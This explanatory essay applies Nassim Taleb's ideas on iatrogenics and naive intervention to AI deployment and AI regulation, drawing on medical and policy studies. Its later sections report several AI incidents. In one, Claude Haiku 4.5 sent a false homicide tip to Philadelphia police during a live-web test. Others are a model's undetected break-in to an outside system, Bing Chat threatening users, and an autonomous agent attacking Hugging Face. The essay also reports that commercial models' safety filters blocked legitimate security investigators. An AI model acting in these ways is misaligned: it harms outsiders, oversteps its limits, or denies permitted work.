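# Taleb's critique of naive intervention, applied to AI deployment and AI regulation

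## What Taleb means by iatrogenics and naive interventionism

Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former options trader who writes about risk and probability. In *Antifragile* (2012), he sorts things by how they respond to disorder. A fragile thing, such as a glass, is harmed by shocks, while an antifragile thing, such as a muscle under exercise, benefits from them up to a point. Much of the book is about people who intervene in bodies, economies and other complex systems to improve them. Taleb holds that these people count the benefits they can see and miss the harms that come later or fall on someone else. He calls such harm iatrogenics, a term from medicine, and calls the habit of ignoring it naive interventionism. People now make similar arguments about artificial intelligence, some against companies that release AI systems hastily and some against governments that would regulate AI heavily.

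### The two terms

Doctors have long used "iatrogenic", from the Greek *iatros* (healer), for illness caused by treatment. Taleb defines iatrogenics more narrowly as net harm. The Week's *Our iatrogenics problem* quotes his definition from the book, "damage from treatment in excess of the benefits", and this damage usually stays hidden or arrives late. By that definition, a drug that makes a dying patient violently sick but saves her life has a side effect but no iatrogenics. Taleb sometimes uses the word more loosely. When he writes that certain policies "may be devoid of iatrogenics", he means the harm itself, before anyone weighs it against the benefit. He also applies the word outside medicine, to harm from any intervention meant to help.

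Naive interventionism is intervening without having weighed the harm against the benefit. The Week describes it as acting "when we have no idea of the break-even point", the point at which harm cancels benefit. A surgeon who never asks about the risks is naive even if the operation happens to succeed, and a patient may die despite a surgeon's careful weighing of the risks. To show that an intervention was naive, a critic therefore has to show what the intervener failed to look at beforehand, as well as the bad outcome.

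### The tonsil survey

Taleb's best-known example is an old survey of children's tonsils. The American Child Health Association studied 1,000 eleven-year-olds in New York City, and the paediatrician Harry Bakwin later used the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to criticise the medical fads of his day. Time's *Medicine: Doctor, Spare the Scalpel* reports that about 61% of the children had already had their tonsils removed, and that doctors who examined the remaining 390 or so advised surgery for nearly half. A second group of doctors then examined the children the first group had judged healthy, and advised surgery for nearly half of them. After a third group's examinations, only 65 of the original 1,000 children still had their tonsils and had not been advised to have them removed.

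To reduce the group from 390 children to 65 in three rounds, the panels must have picked an average of about 45% for surgery each time, leaving roughly 215 children after the first round and 118 after the second. Each new panel saw a healthier group, because colleagues had already taken out the children who looked worst, yet the share marked for surgery hardly changed. If the doctors had been detecting disease, that share should have fallen steeply. They seem instead to have expected roughly a certain share of any group to need the operation, and to have kept finding that many. There is similar evidence from outside New York. In the 1960s, Jack Wennberg and Alan Gittelson found that doctors in one Vermont town had removed the tonsils of 20% of children before the age of 15, while doctors in the next town had removed those of 60%. Lown Institute's *New study reveals long-term risks of tonsillectomy*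 attributes the gap to differences between the doctors rather than the patients.

The survey measured advice, not health, so it is good evidence of an urge to act but no evidence that the operation hurt anyone. Bakwin blamed the tonsil craze for many cases of pneumonia and polio, and for 80 deaths a year from anaesthetic overdoses. Surgery is safer now, but according to the University of Birmingham, one patient in 25 still returns to hospital and one in 40,000 dies. Children with very frequent, severe sore throats who have the operation can expect one fewer sore throat over the following year, and after two years the difference has gone. A child with normal tonsils presumably has nothing to gain, so even a small risk makes the operation a net loss.

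### Why the harm goes unseen

Most children with sore throats get better with or without surgery, but a surgeon who operates still gets the credit because the recovery follows the operation. The same Birmingham account mentions links between tonsillectomy and later diabetes and inflammatory bowel disease. If those links are causal, the patients who fall ill will do so years later, in the care of other doctors, and will have no reason to suspect the operation. According to Taylor Pearson's notes on the book, Taleb uses the name "fragilistas" for people who promote interventions like this, whose benefits are "small and visible" and whose side effects are "potentially severe and invisible".

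Incentives make this worse when the person who acts does not bear the harm. Taleb's example is the banking crisis. In a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in Farnam Street's *Five Rules to help you Learn to Love Volatility*, he describes bankers who took on exposure to rare events, collected bonuses in the quiet years, and left taxpayers with the losses. His remedy is "skin in the game", meaning that decision makers should share in any harm they cause. Politicians face a related pressure, because voters do not reward them for a crisis that waiting prevented. Taleb thinks that the American central banker Alan Greenspan did harm by smoothing out economic fluctuations. But in an article that Farnam Street's *Suppressing Volatility* summarises, he concedes that inaction would have been hard to justify in a democracy, where each candidate must promise a better outcome than the other.

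Delay also makes the cause of harm harder to identify. If someone keeps adding sand to a pile until it collapses, onlookers blame the last grain and overlook the shape of the pile. Taleb says forests work the same way. Without small fires, dead wood builds up until one fire burns everything, and by then the earlier years of firefighting look like a success. These examples explain how harm could go unnoticed, but they don't establish that any particular policy has hidden harm.

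### Harm that grows faster than its cause

Taleb thinks that harm often grows faster than its cause, which he calls nonlinear harm. If harm always grew in proportion to its cause, small hidden harms might be tolerable. A large stone dropped on a man's head may kill him, whereas the same weight in pebbles, dropped one at a time, will only annoy him. Taleb's *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles* (2012), a draft chapter of the book, takes its title from this example.

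Suppose that harm is the square of the dose. A steady dose of 5 does 25 units of harm each time. Doses that alternate between 0 and 10 have the same average, but they do 0 and then 100 units, which averages 50. The patient has taken no more in total and has suffered twice the harm. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, turn this comparison into a measure of fragility. If f(x) is the harm from a dose x, and the dose swings above and below x by an amount λ, then

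F(x, λ) = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)] / 2 − f(x)

which is the average harm of the uneven doses minus the harm of the even one. In the example F is 50 − 25 = 25. When harm is the square of the dose, F always works out to λ², so the extra harm depends only on the size of the swing and not at all on the average dose. When harm is simply proportional to the dose, F is zero and only the total counts. Averages can therefore mislead badly. In Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) Taleb imagines a grandmother who spends two hours at 70°F, and then the same grandmother with one hour at 0°F and one at 140°F.

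A long run of small interventions that look harmless is therefore poor evidence about a large one. If a dose of 1 does one unit of harm, years of such doses would not reveal that a dose of 10 does a hundred. Taleb and West argue that one can gauge this exposure from how harm accelerates, without knowing the probability of each shock. That makes the task easier, but it still requires knowing how the curve bends over the range that matters. Many medical responses level off at high doses, and where the curve bends the other way, the advice reverses. For tumours of that kind, they suggest uneven treatment, such as 120% of the usual dose followed by 80%.

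### The sicker the patient, the more risk is worth taking

In chapter 21 of *Antifragile*, Taleb applies the same reasoning to the severity of the patient's condition instead of the dose. Shortform, a service that summarises books, reports his figures for a drug for high blood pressure. The drug helps 5.6% of patients whose blood pressure is mildly raised, 26% of those in the high range and 72% of those in the severe range, while the side effects stay the same. Doctors must therefore treat about 18 patients in the mild group for one to benefit, about four in the high group and fewer than two in the severe group. For each patient it helps, the drug exposes roughly thirteen times as many people to side effects in the mild group as in the severe group.

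Taleb (2018) shows in *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* that if the number of patients doctors must treat for one to benefit rises ever more steeply as the illness gets milder, so does the harm per benefit. A mild condition then carries, in his words, "disproportionally more iatrogenics". A dying patient has little left to lose and can reasonably try an experimental drug. A healthy person has much more to lose, so according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Antifragile*, prescribing them a preventive drug requires great confidence both that it works and that it has no serious side effects. The blood-pressure figures count how many patients benefit but don't measure how much, and a mild patient spared a stroke has gained a great deal.

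### What Taleb wants people to do

Taleb applies the severity rule to governments too. In *Nassim Taleb Takes a Shot at Libertarianism*, a repost of his remarks, he opposes drugs for mild illness, favours their aggressive use in severe illness, and wants government intervention only when necessary, "mostly to prevent systemic effects". Systemic harm spreads through a connected system instead of staying where it began. The non-naive precautionary principle, which he later wrote with co-authors, also addresses this kind of harm.

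Taleb also worries about doing too little. *Taleb on Burkeanism and Non Naive Interventionism*, by the legal scholar Blackman (2013), reproduces a passage from chapter 7 in which Taleb complains that people over-intervene where the benefits are small and the risks large, and under-intervene in emergencies. He thinks the two faults are connected, because needless interventions use up resources that emergencies will require. In the newspaper article, he writes that the state should be there for "emergency-room surgery" and should get better at it.

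Taleb prefers removal to addition when both are options. He calls this via negativa, after the theological tradition of describing God by what God is not. Quitting smoking is likely to help a smoker more than any pill, and it does not require predicting how a new substance will behave in the body. The preference makes sense only if the thing removed is a recent addition, such as cigarettes, junk food or a bad law. It does not extend to a tonsillectomy, which removes a part that the body has always had.

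Taleb also makes an exception for limits on size, concentration and speed, which he thinks are generally beneficial because harm can be nonlinear. If damage rises faster than the size of the thing that fails, one giant company or one very fast car is more dangerous than several small or slow ones that add up to the same amount. He accepts enforced speed limits on highways for this reason. But he is suspicious of street signs, and cites the Dutch town of Drachten, where safety improved after the authorities removed them, he believes because drivers had to pay attention again. He warns against concluding from Drachten that a society should remove all its rules. He wants a "systematic protocol to determine when to intervene and when to leave systems alone".

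### Neighbouring ideas

Iatrogenics in the strict sense occurs only when an intervention's harm exceeds its benefit. A drug can have side effects, which its maker prints on the packet and a doctor can weigh against the benefit, without being iatrogenic in this sense. Iatrogenics also differs from the "unanticipated consequences" that the sociologist Robert K. Merton described in a 1936 essay. Those may be welcome or unwelcome, but the actor must have failed to foresee them. Iatrogenics is always a loss, and somebody may have foreseen it, like the banker who hides a risk that others will pay for.

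Taleb's account of iatrogenics is closest to that of the social critic Ivan Illich (1975), whose *Medical Nemesis* distinguishes three levels of iatrogenesis. Clinical iatrogenesis covers the conditions that remedies, doctors and hospitals directly cause. Social iatrogenesis is the damage done by the way a society organises health care, as when medical bureaucracy makes people dependent and takes away their right to look after themselves. Cultural iatrogenesis is the loss of people's own capacity to face pain, weakness and death. Illich anticipated the blood-pressure example, arguing that the drugs were worth their risks in the few malignant cases but did more harm than good to the 10 to 20 million other Americans whom doctors wanted to treat. He went much further than Taleb, who still supports surgery for the right patient. Illich thought that remedies for iatrogenesis tend to cause more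 of it, and that only a recovery of self-care among lay people could end this cycle.

### The objection about picked examples

*Antifragile* argues largely by example, and its critics doubt that the examples prove much. Astral Codex Ten asks whether financial options, evolution and exercise have anything in common, and objects that Taleb simply asserts that Spartan soldiers are antifragile and bloggers fragile. Taleb also compares Lebanon with Syria, which was similarly wealthy a century earlier, and credits Lebanon's far higher standard of living in 2012 to a state that left things alone. But by the time of the review, Lebanon's economy was collapsing. A reviewer in the trade magazine Drug Development & Delivery (2014) found the theory sound enough until Taleb applied it to specialist fields such as medicine.

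More seriously, the book does not count the interventions that worked. Even Illich, who was far more hostile to doctors than Taleb, granted that pneumonia deaths fell by 5 to 8 percent a year once antibiotics and the related sulpha drugs came on the market, and that immunisation had almost wiped out paralytic polio. Without a count of such successes, a reader cannot tell whether the tonsil craze was typical of medicine or one of its worst episodes.

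Taleb can fairly answer part of this. He does not need to show that most interventions fail to show that people act without looking at the harm, and the tonsil survey supports that much for one profession. He could add that any count would make interventions look better than they are, because successes show up at once and some of the harm appears only after the counting stops. But if no count could ever show that an intervention was safe, the suspicion of hidden harm cannot be tested, and a presumption against acting in mild cases needs at least a rough idea of how often such harm exists. Medical researchers can estimate this by following treated and untreated patients for long enough, and the modern evidence on tonsils fits Taleb's severity rule rather well. Controlled comparisons are much rarer in economics and politics, where his examples suggest which harms an intervener should look for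 but not how common they are.

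## The argument against hasty AI deployment

Critics of hasty AI deployment, meaning the use of AI systems in the world rather than research on them, reason much as Taleb does about surgeons and central bankers. They argue that society is a complex system, whose parts react to one another, and that releasing an AI system widely is an intervention in it. In their view, the benefits appear immediately, but the harms come later and fall mostly on people other than those who released the system. They conclude that whoever releases an AI system should first show that it does more good than harm.

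Complexity matters because an AI tool can change the conditions it was built for. *Potential Trade-Offs and Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Beam and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that researchers trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. The model rated patients who also had asthma as less likely to die. They did survive more often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers noticed the mistake, but a hospital that relied on the model might have given these patients less care and so removed the reason they survived. A sound model can gradually go wrong in the same way, because doctors who rely on it change how they work, while its predictions still depend on their old habits.

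The premises explain why people who release an AI system would tend to overrate it, but they do not establish that any particular system does net harm. To reach the conclusion, a critic also needs the moral rule that whoever puts others at risk owes them evidence first. If Taleb's severity rule applies here too, a tool for screening healthy people needs stronger evidence than one for patients whom doctors cannot otherwise help.

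### Who argues this way

In *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, de Kok proposes the term "AI-trogenic harm" for unintentional harm that AI causes in healthcare. The term covers such harm even when the benefits outweigh it, so it is broader than iatrogenics in Taleb's strict sense. The paper uses a new term because iatrogenic harm usually traces back to one act by a known person, such as a surgeon's slip, whereas harm from an AI tool may arise from its data, its code and the hospital's practices together. For example, the American health company Optum had an algorithm for finding patients with complex conditions who would benefit from preventive care. It relied on past spending data and missed more than half of the Black patients with such conditions.

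De Kok thinks harms like this can reinforce one another. Patients who distrust a biased tool participate less in their care, and their records become poorer, which makes the bias worse. The essay draws on medical ethics rather than Taleb, and it presents the term as compatible with either strict or permissive policy.

*The iatrogenic potential of human intervention in artificial intelligence* (2018), an article in Psychology Today, names Taleb, but it is about people interfering with AI, so in its analogy AI is the patient rather than the doctor. Other writers make arguments of the same form as Taleb's without using his vocabulary. Chen and colleagues, for instance, write of "unintended (but predictable) consequences".

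### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy provides a test of the claim that harms come late. Endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. Across 20 randomised trials, it raised the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors who regularly use such software perform without it. They too make an argument like Taleb's without using his terms, suggesting that "do no harm" should apply to physicians' capability as well as to patients.

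Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021. After that, the date of an appointment decided whether the software was on or off, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

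In the later period, the detection rate with the software on was 25.3%. Anyone who looked only at that period would conclude that the software had raised the rate by 2.9 points, although the doctors had done at least as well on their own before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit because the doctors in the unaided group were already used to the software and did worse without it.

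This harm developed within three months, but a hospital that always leaves the software on would not notice it until the software failed. Any cancers that grow from missed adenomas would appear years later.

The study is observational, though, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the endoscope. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as expected if those rates were partly luck. Doctors still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination.

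The researchers assume that doctors come to rely on the software and pay less attention when working without it, but they did not test this. One of them, Yuichi Mori, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that it has no established remedy. The study gives reason to worry about hidden harm, but it does not show that patients became sicker.

### A false tip to the police

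A second case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by its models on real websites and servers. In one test, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". On 18 July the model reached a police website about unsolved murders and submitted a tip saying that the writer recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the website contained no description.

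Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to the police in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam and never reached the staff who vet tips.

The police and the victim's family had no part in the test and nothing to gain from it, which fits the premise that the harm falls on others. Anthropic got some bad publicity. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing of the tip until the company told them. A company that kept quiet might therefore have suffered no consequences.

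The case fits the premise of delay less well, because the harm occurred that day and only its discovery came late. The harm was also small. Anthropic judged that the incidents in its report had "minimal real-world impact", and that seems right for this tip, though largely because of the police's safeguards. Late discovery still matters, because nobody can correct the cause of an error they have not noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a model's break-in to an outside system in January 2026 that the company had still not discovered by the end of July.

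The false tip happened in a test, not a deployment, but it is relevant to the argument because the test ran on the live internet and reached people outside the company. Anthropic had given some thought to harm and had listed forbidden acts, but the list omitted the act that caused the trouble. That is a milder fault than Taleb's naive interventionism, and telling people to think about harm would not have fixed it. Part of the company's response was via negativa: it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour.

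### When a hundred hospitals share one tool

Both cases involve limited errors. Nonlinear harm, which grows faster than its cause, gives a further reason to worry when many users depend on one system. Suppose that a hundred hospitals each use an AI tool with a 1% chance of a serious error on any given day, and that the total harm is the square of the number of hospitals where the tool fails that day. Harm might grow this way because one hospital in trouble can send patients to its neighbours, while a hundred in trouble at once cannot. If N is the number of failures in a day, the expected harm is

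E[N²] = Var(N) + (E[N])²

The expected number of failures, E[N], is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the hospitals have separate tools that fail independently, the variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99, and the expected harm is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99. If they all share one tool, it fails everywhere or nowhere. The harm is then 100² = 10,000 on one day in a hundred and zero on the others, so the expected harm is 100. The expected number of failures is still 1, so a regulator or buyer who looked only at the average failure rate would see no difference.

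Sharing a tool also makes the danger harder to notice. With separate tools, at least one hospital has a failure on about 63% of days, so staff have many chances to learn from failures. A shared tool has a 74% chance of going 30 days without any failure, and after such a month it looks like the safer choice.

Most real arrangements probably fall between the two, as when tools from different makers are built on the same underlying model. If ρ is the correlation between failures at any two hospitals, the expected harm is 1.99 + 98.01ρ, so a correlation of only 0.1 raises it from about 2 to about 12.

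This result depends on the assumed curve. If harm were proportional to the number of failures, the expected harm would be 1 under either arrangement. A shared tool may be better made, and its maker can repair it everywhere at once, but it would have to fail about fifty times less often to do no more harm than the separate tools in this example.

### Trial and error

Defenders of quick release can appeal to Taleb himself, who praises trial and error as long as each error is small and teaches something. A company that releases a system to a few users, watches what happens and then widens access seems to be doing what he recommends. The premise that the company is making one wide intervention then fails. The premise that harms appear late is also weaker, because early users may reveal a harm while it is still small.

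Staged release works best when errors show up quickly and stay separate. A company that widened access every month would have done so twice in the 72 days before Anthropic found the false tip. Small trials can also mislead when harm is nonlinear. In the hospital example, a pilot at one hospital would have an expected harm of 0.01 a day. Multiplying that by 100 would predict an expected harm of 1 a day for the full release, but the actual figure for a shared tool is 100 a day.

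Another reply is that AI is not spreading hastily where the stakes are high. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, organisations that predict criminal risk, insurance risk or child maltreatment mostly use decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a major reason, since developers find it hard to test a complex model for every situation it may meet. The essay cites a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate when its maker, the medical software company Epic, tested it internally. Where this account holds, it also contradicts the premise that AI is widely released, so the argument against hasty deployment applies to few systems. The reply is weaker for AI agents that act on the open web, such as the one that wrote to the Philadelphia police.

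The buyer of an AI system is often not the person at risk. This weakens another objection, that selling AI is not an intervention in Taleb's sense because nobody has to buy it. On this view, his interveners mostly act on other people, as a doctor does on a child, whereas a hospital buys software for its own use. But the Polish centres switched the software on or off according to the date, and the trial did not need patients' consent because the device already had routine approval. The Philadelphia police had not chosen to use Claude at all.

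### Deployment that researchers tested first

Some AI has already passed the kind of check that the argument requires. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). In the AI group, AI sorted the mammograms into those for one radiologist and those for two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. An earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported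 mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

The researchers also looked for late harm. If AI had caused radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, many of these would have surfaced as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with a modest increase as well as with the 12% reduction that Ecancer reports. The trial's main aim was to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it succeeded.

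For this use of AI, the trial largely undermines the premise that harm appears late, because the researchers waited for the most obvious late harm and found no sign of it. The conclusion still holds, since the trial is an example of people showing that a tool is safe enough before wider use. The trial also doesn't settle whether radiologists lose skill. If the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, a decline in their unaided reading would make AI look better than it was, as may have happened in Poland.

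Such evidence also takes years to gather. The first women entered the trial in April 2021, and the full results appeared in January 2026. If AI finds 67 more of every 1,000 cancers, women whose hospitals wait for the results lose the chance of an earlier diagnosis. Chen and colleagues accept that people may reasonably demand more of automated systems than of humans, but warn that waiting for perfection could lead to deaths. Farnam Street's account of Taleb's ideas likewise treats inaction as a choice with its own unwanted consequences.

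The objection is that the conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true, because the people who release AI are not the only ones who owe evidence. De Kok replies that naming the harms does not rule out learning by trial and error, and only makes clear what people give up when they rely on it. In Sweden, however, until the trial began to produce results, nobody could have measured what was being lost by waiting.

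## The argument against heavy AI regulation

Opponents of heavy AI regulation see a law as an intervention in a complex system, just as critics of hasty deployment see the release of a product. Their argument has four premises. First, regulators cannot foresee what AI will become, so they write rules for the systems they already know. Second, people respond to those rules in ways that regulators neither intend nor track. Third, the largest losses are products and cures that never appear, and nobody can name the people who would have benefited. A woman who would have had an earlier diagnosis if her hospital had adopted AI sooner, for example, does not know that she lost anything. Fourth, rules tend to outlast the reasons for them. Opponents conclude that governments should leave AI alone unless they have strong evidence of harm.

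Like the argument against hasty deployment, the argument against heavy regulation also needs a moral rule, in this case that whoever restricts other people owes them evidence first. Some benefits of regulation are as hard to see as its costs, because people will never know that a rule saved them by keeping a dangerous product off the market.

### From permissionless innovation to resilience

One version of the argument takes its name from *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), a book by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer. He argues that people should be free by default to experiment with new technologies, and that anyone who wants to stop them must make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks society can deal with most other problems as they arise. Thierer draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that trial and error makes societies safer than trying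 to anticipate every danger, a view Taleb shares only where the errors are small.

The International Center for Law and Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* makes the stronger claim that no regulator, federal or state, has the knowledge to determine what AI should become, and that politics would turn even limited oversight into extensive control. It credits these ideas to the Austrian and Virginia schools of economics rather than to Taleb. Austrian economists stress that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and Virginia economists study how officials and lobbies pursue their own interests. But a regulator often does not need to know what AI should become. To ban sexual deepfakes of real people, for example, lawmakers only have to recognise a harm. The objection that regulators know too little is stronger against rules that prescribe how developers must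 build their systems.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, object only to what they call "extraordinary" interventions. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list three marks of such interventions: they respond to expected harms rather than ones that have occurred, they restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse, and they bypass normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The AI laws of Colorado and the European Union both went through legislatures, so they lack at least the third.

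They mainly argue against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best. A government serious about nonproliferation would therefore have to license models and restrict open-weight ones. Even then, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the policy. The damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences, just as in Taleb's forest example, where suppressing small fires makes the eventual large fire worse.

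Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on resilience, such as better computer security for hospitals and power grids and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. They concede that defenders may struggle at first and that restricting access to advanced systems might help for a while.

The essay does not mention Taleb. But in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that the same two writers argue against the precautionary principle in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). Casper and his colleagues cite a paper by Taleb and co-authors for that principle. Someone can evidently reason as Taleb does about intervention and still reject his views on precaution.

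### When ignorance is a reason to regulate

Casper and colleagues accept that people understand AI poorly, but they see this as a reason to adopt some rules now. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance may be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but process rules produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 goals for process rules, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

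Without such rules, waiting for evidence can mean that nobody collects it. Lawyers warn companies against writing down dangers, since an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side in court. After Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats against users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A clean record can also mislead, as it did before the *Challenger* disaster, when nine successful launches encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

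Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. That is a reason to check who is asking, although a self-serving request can still be sound. They also answer the fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones by arguing that, if this happens, it will be because the new information persuaded lawmakers. This doesn't fully answer the International Center for Law and Economics, which expects political pressure to expand the rules whatever the information shows.

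Process rules can also burden developers. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of registering large AI systems practically negligible, because at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That may be true for the few companies that build the most advanced models, but evidence from European privacy law suggests that paperwork can be much harder for smaller developers to bear.

### The apps that never appeared

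The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies use personal data, took effect on 25 May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available started 2018 at 2.8 million and fell by almost a million during the year, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%. The researchers also surveyed 650 German developers, of whom 85% named administrative burdens as a challenge of the law. One in seven had removed an app, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

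The researchers worry most about the apps that never appeared. If developers launch an app whenever they expect its revenue to exceed its cost, then the law, which raises the cost and lowers the revenue, makes them abandon the least promising ideas. If developers could predict success perfectly, users would lose only apps that hardly anyone wanted. If success were pure luck, halving the number of new apps would also halve the number of hits. Luck seems to play a large part, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. The researchers use a model of the market to estimate that users would eventually lose 32% of their consumer surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay.

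Kollnig and Binns, in a response on the University of Oxford's website (2022), argue that Google itself removed many of the missing apps. In late 2017 the company announced a technical standard that apps would have to meet, then carried out the first major clear-out in the store's ten-year history. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store saw no comparable drop.

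Google's clear-out is a strong objection to the figure for departures but a weaker one to the figure for new apps, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which the clear-out did not affect. Departures also matter less to users, because the apps that left tended to have few users. The figure for new apps is weaker for a different reason. The law applies to any company in the world that handles the data of people in the EU, so the researchers had hardly any unaffected apps for comparison, and a market with millions of apps might have attracted fewer newcomers even without the law.

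Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of what users lose also leaves out the social value of better privacy. They have evidence of a loss but have not shown iatrogenics in Taleb's strict sense.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lifted the block late that month. Only Italy did this, so researchers could compare its programmers with those of neighbouring countries. They used GitHub, where programmers store and share code, much of it publicly.

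Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days. That figure covers only releases (finished versions of software) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Other measures of output did not change significantly.

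*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this paper with a larger study of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, covering four working days before the block began and four after. Overall, the block had no significant effect on output. The estimated chance that a user did any productive work on a given day rose by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 23%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. Less experienced users produced more, and project owners accepted more of their code. Experienced users resolved slightly fewer reported problems. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that they could not easily correct, or distracting them.

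Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found instead that less experienced programmers lost the most productivity from the block. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. The longer period may explain part of the disagreement, since the benefit Kreitmeir and Raschky found for beginners was already shrinking after two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as less experienced, which is only a rough guide to skill.

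The block does show that people respond to rules in ways regulators don't intend. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location jumped in Italy, and some programmers presumably kept using ChatGPT through them. Others could switch to GitHub's AI assistant, which remained available. The studies therefore measure the effect of losing one product among several, and losing all such tools might have a larger effect.

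The block and the GDPR are both poor guides to the harm done by current AI law. The block removed a popular product overnight, whereas AI laws mostly impose duties on developers and users after long notice. The GDPR regulates personal data, and the study of it concerns phone apps, many made by small developers. Neither case involves a medical treatment, so the claim about lost cures rests on examples such as the Swedish mammography trial, which took years.

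### Safeguards that got in the way

Laws may require companies to build safeguards into their AI systems, and those safeguards can themselves cause harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 attack on the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. An autonomous AI agent entered through a malicious dataset and left a log of more than 17,000 events. To reconstruct the attack with AI, Hugging Face's security team had to submit the attacker's real commands and code. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Fortune, 2026), on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days.

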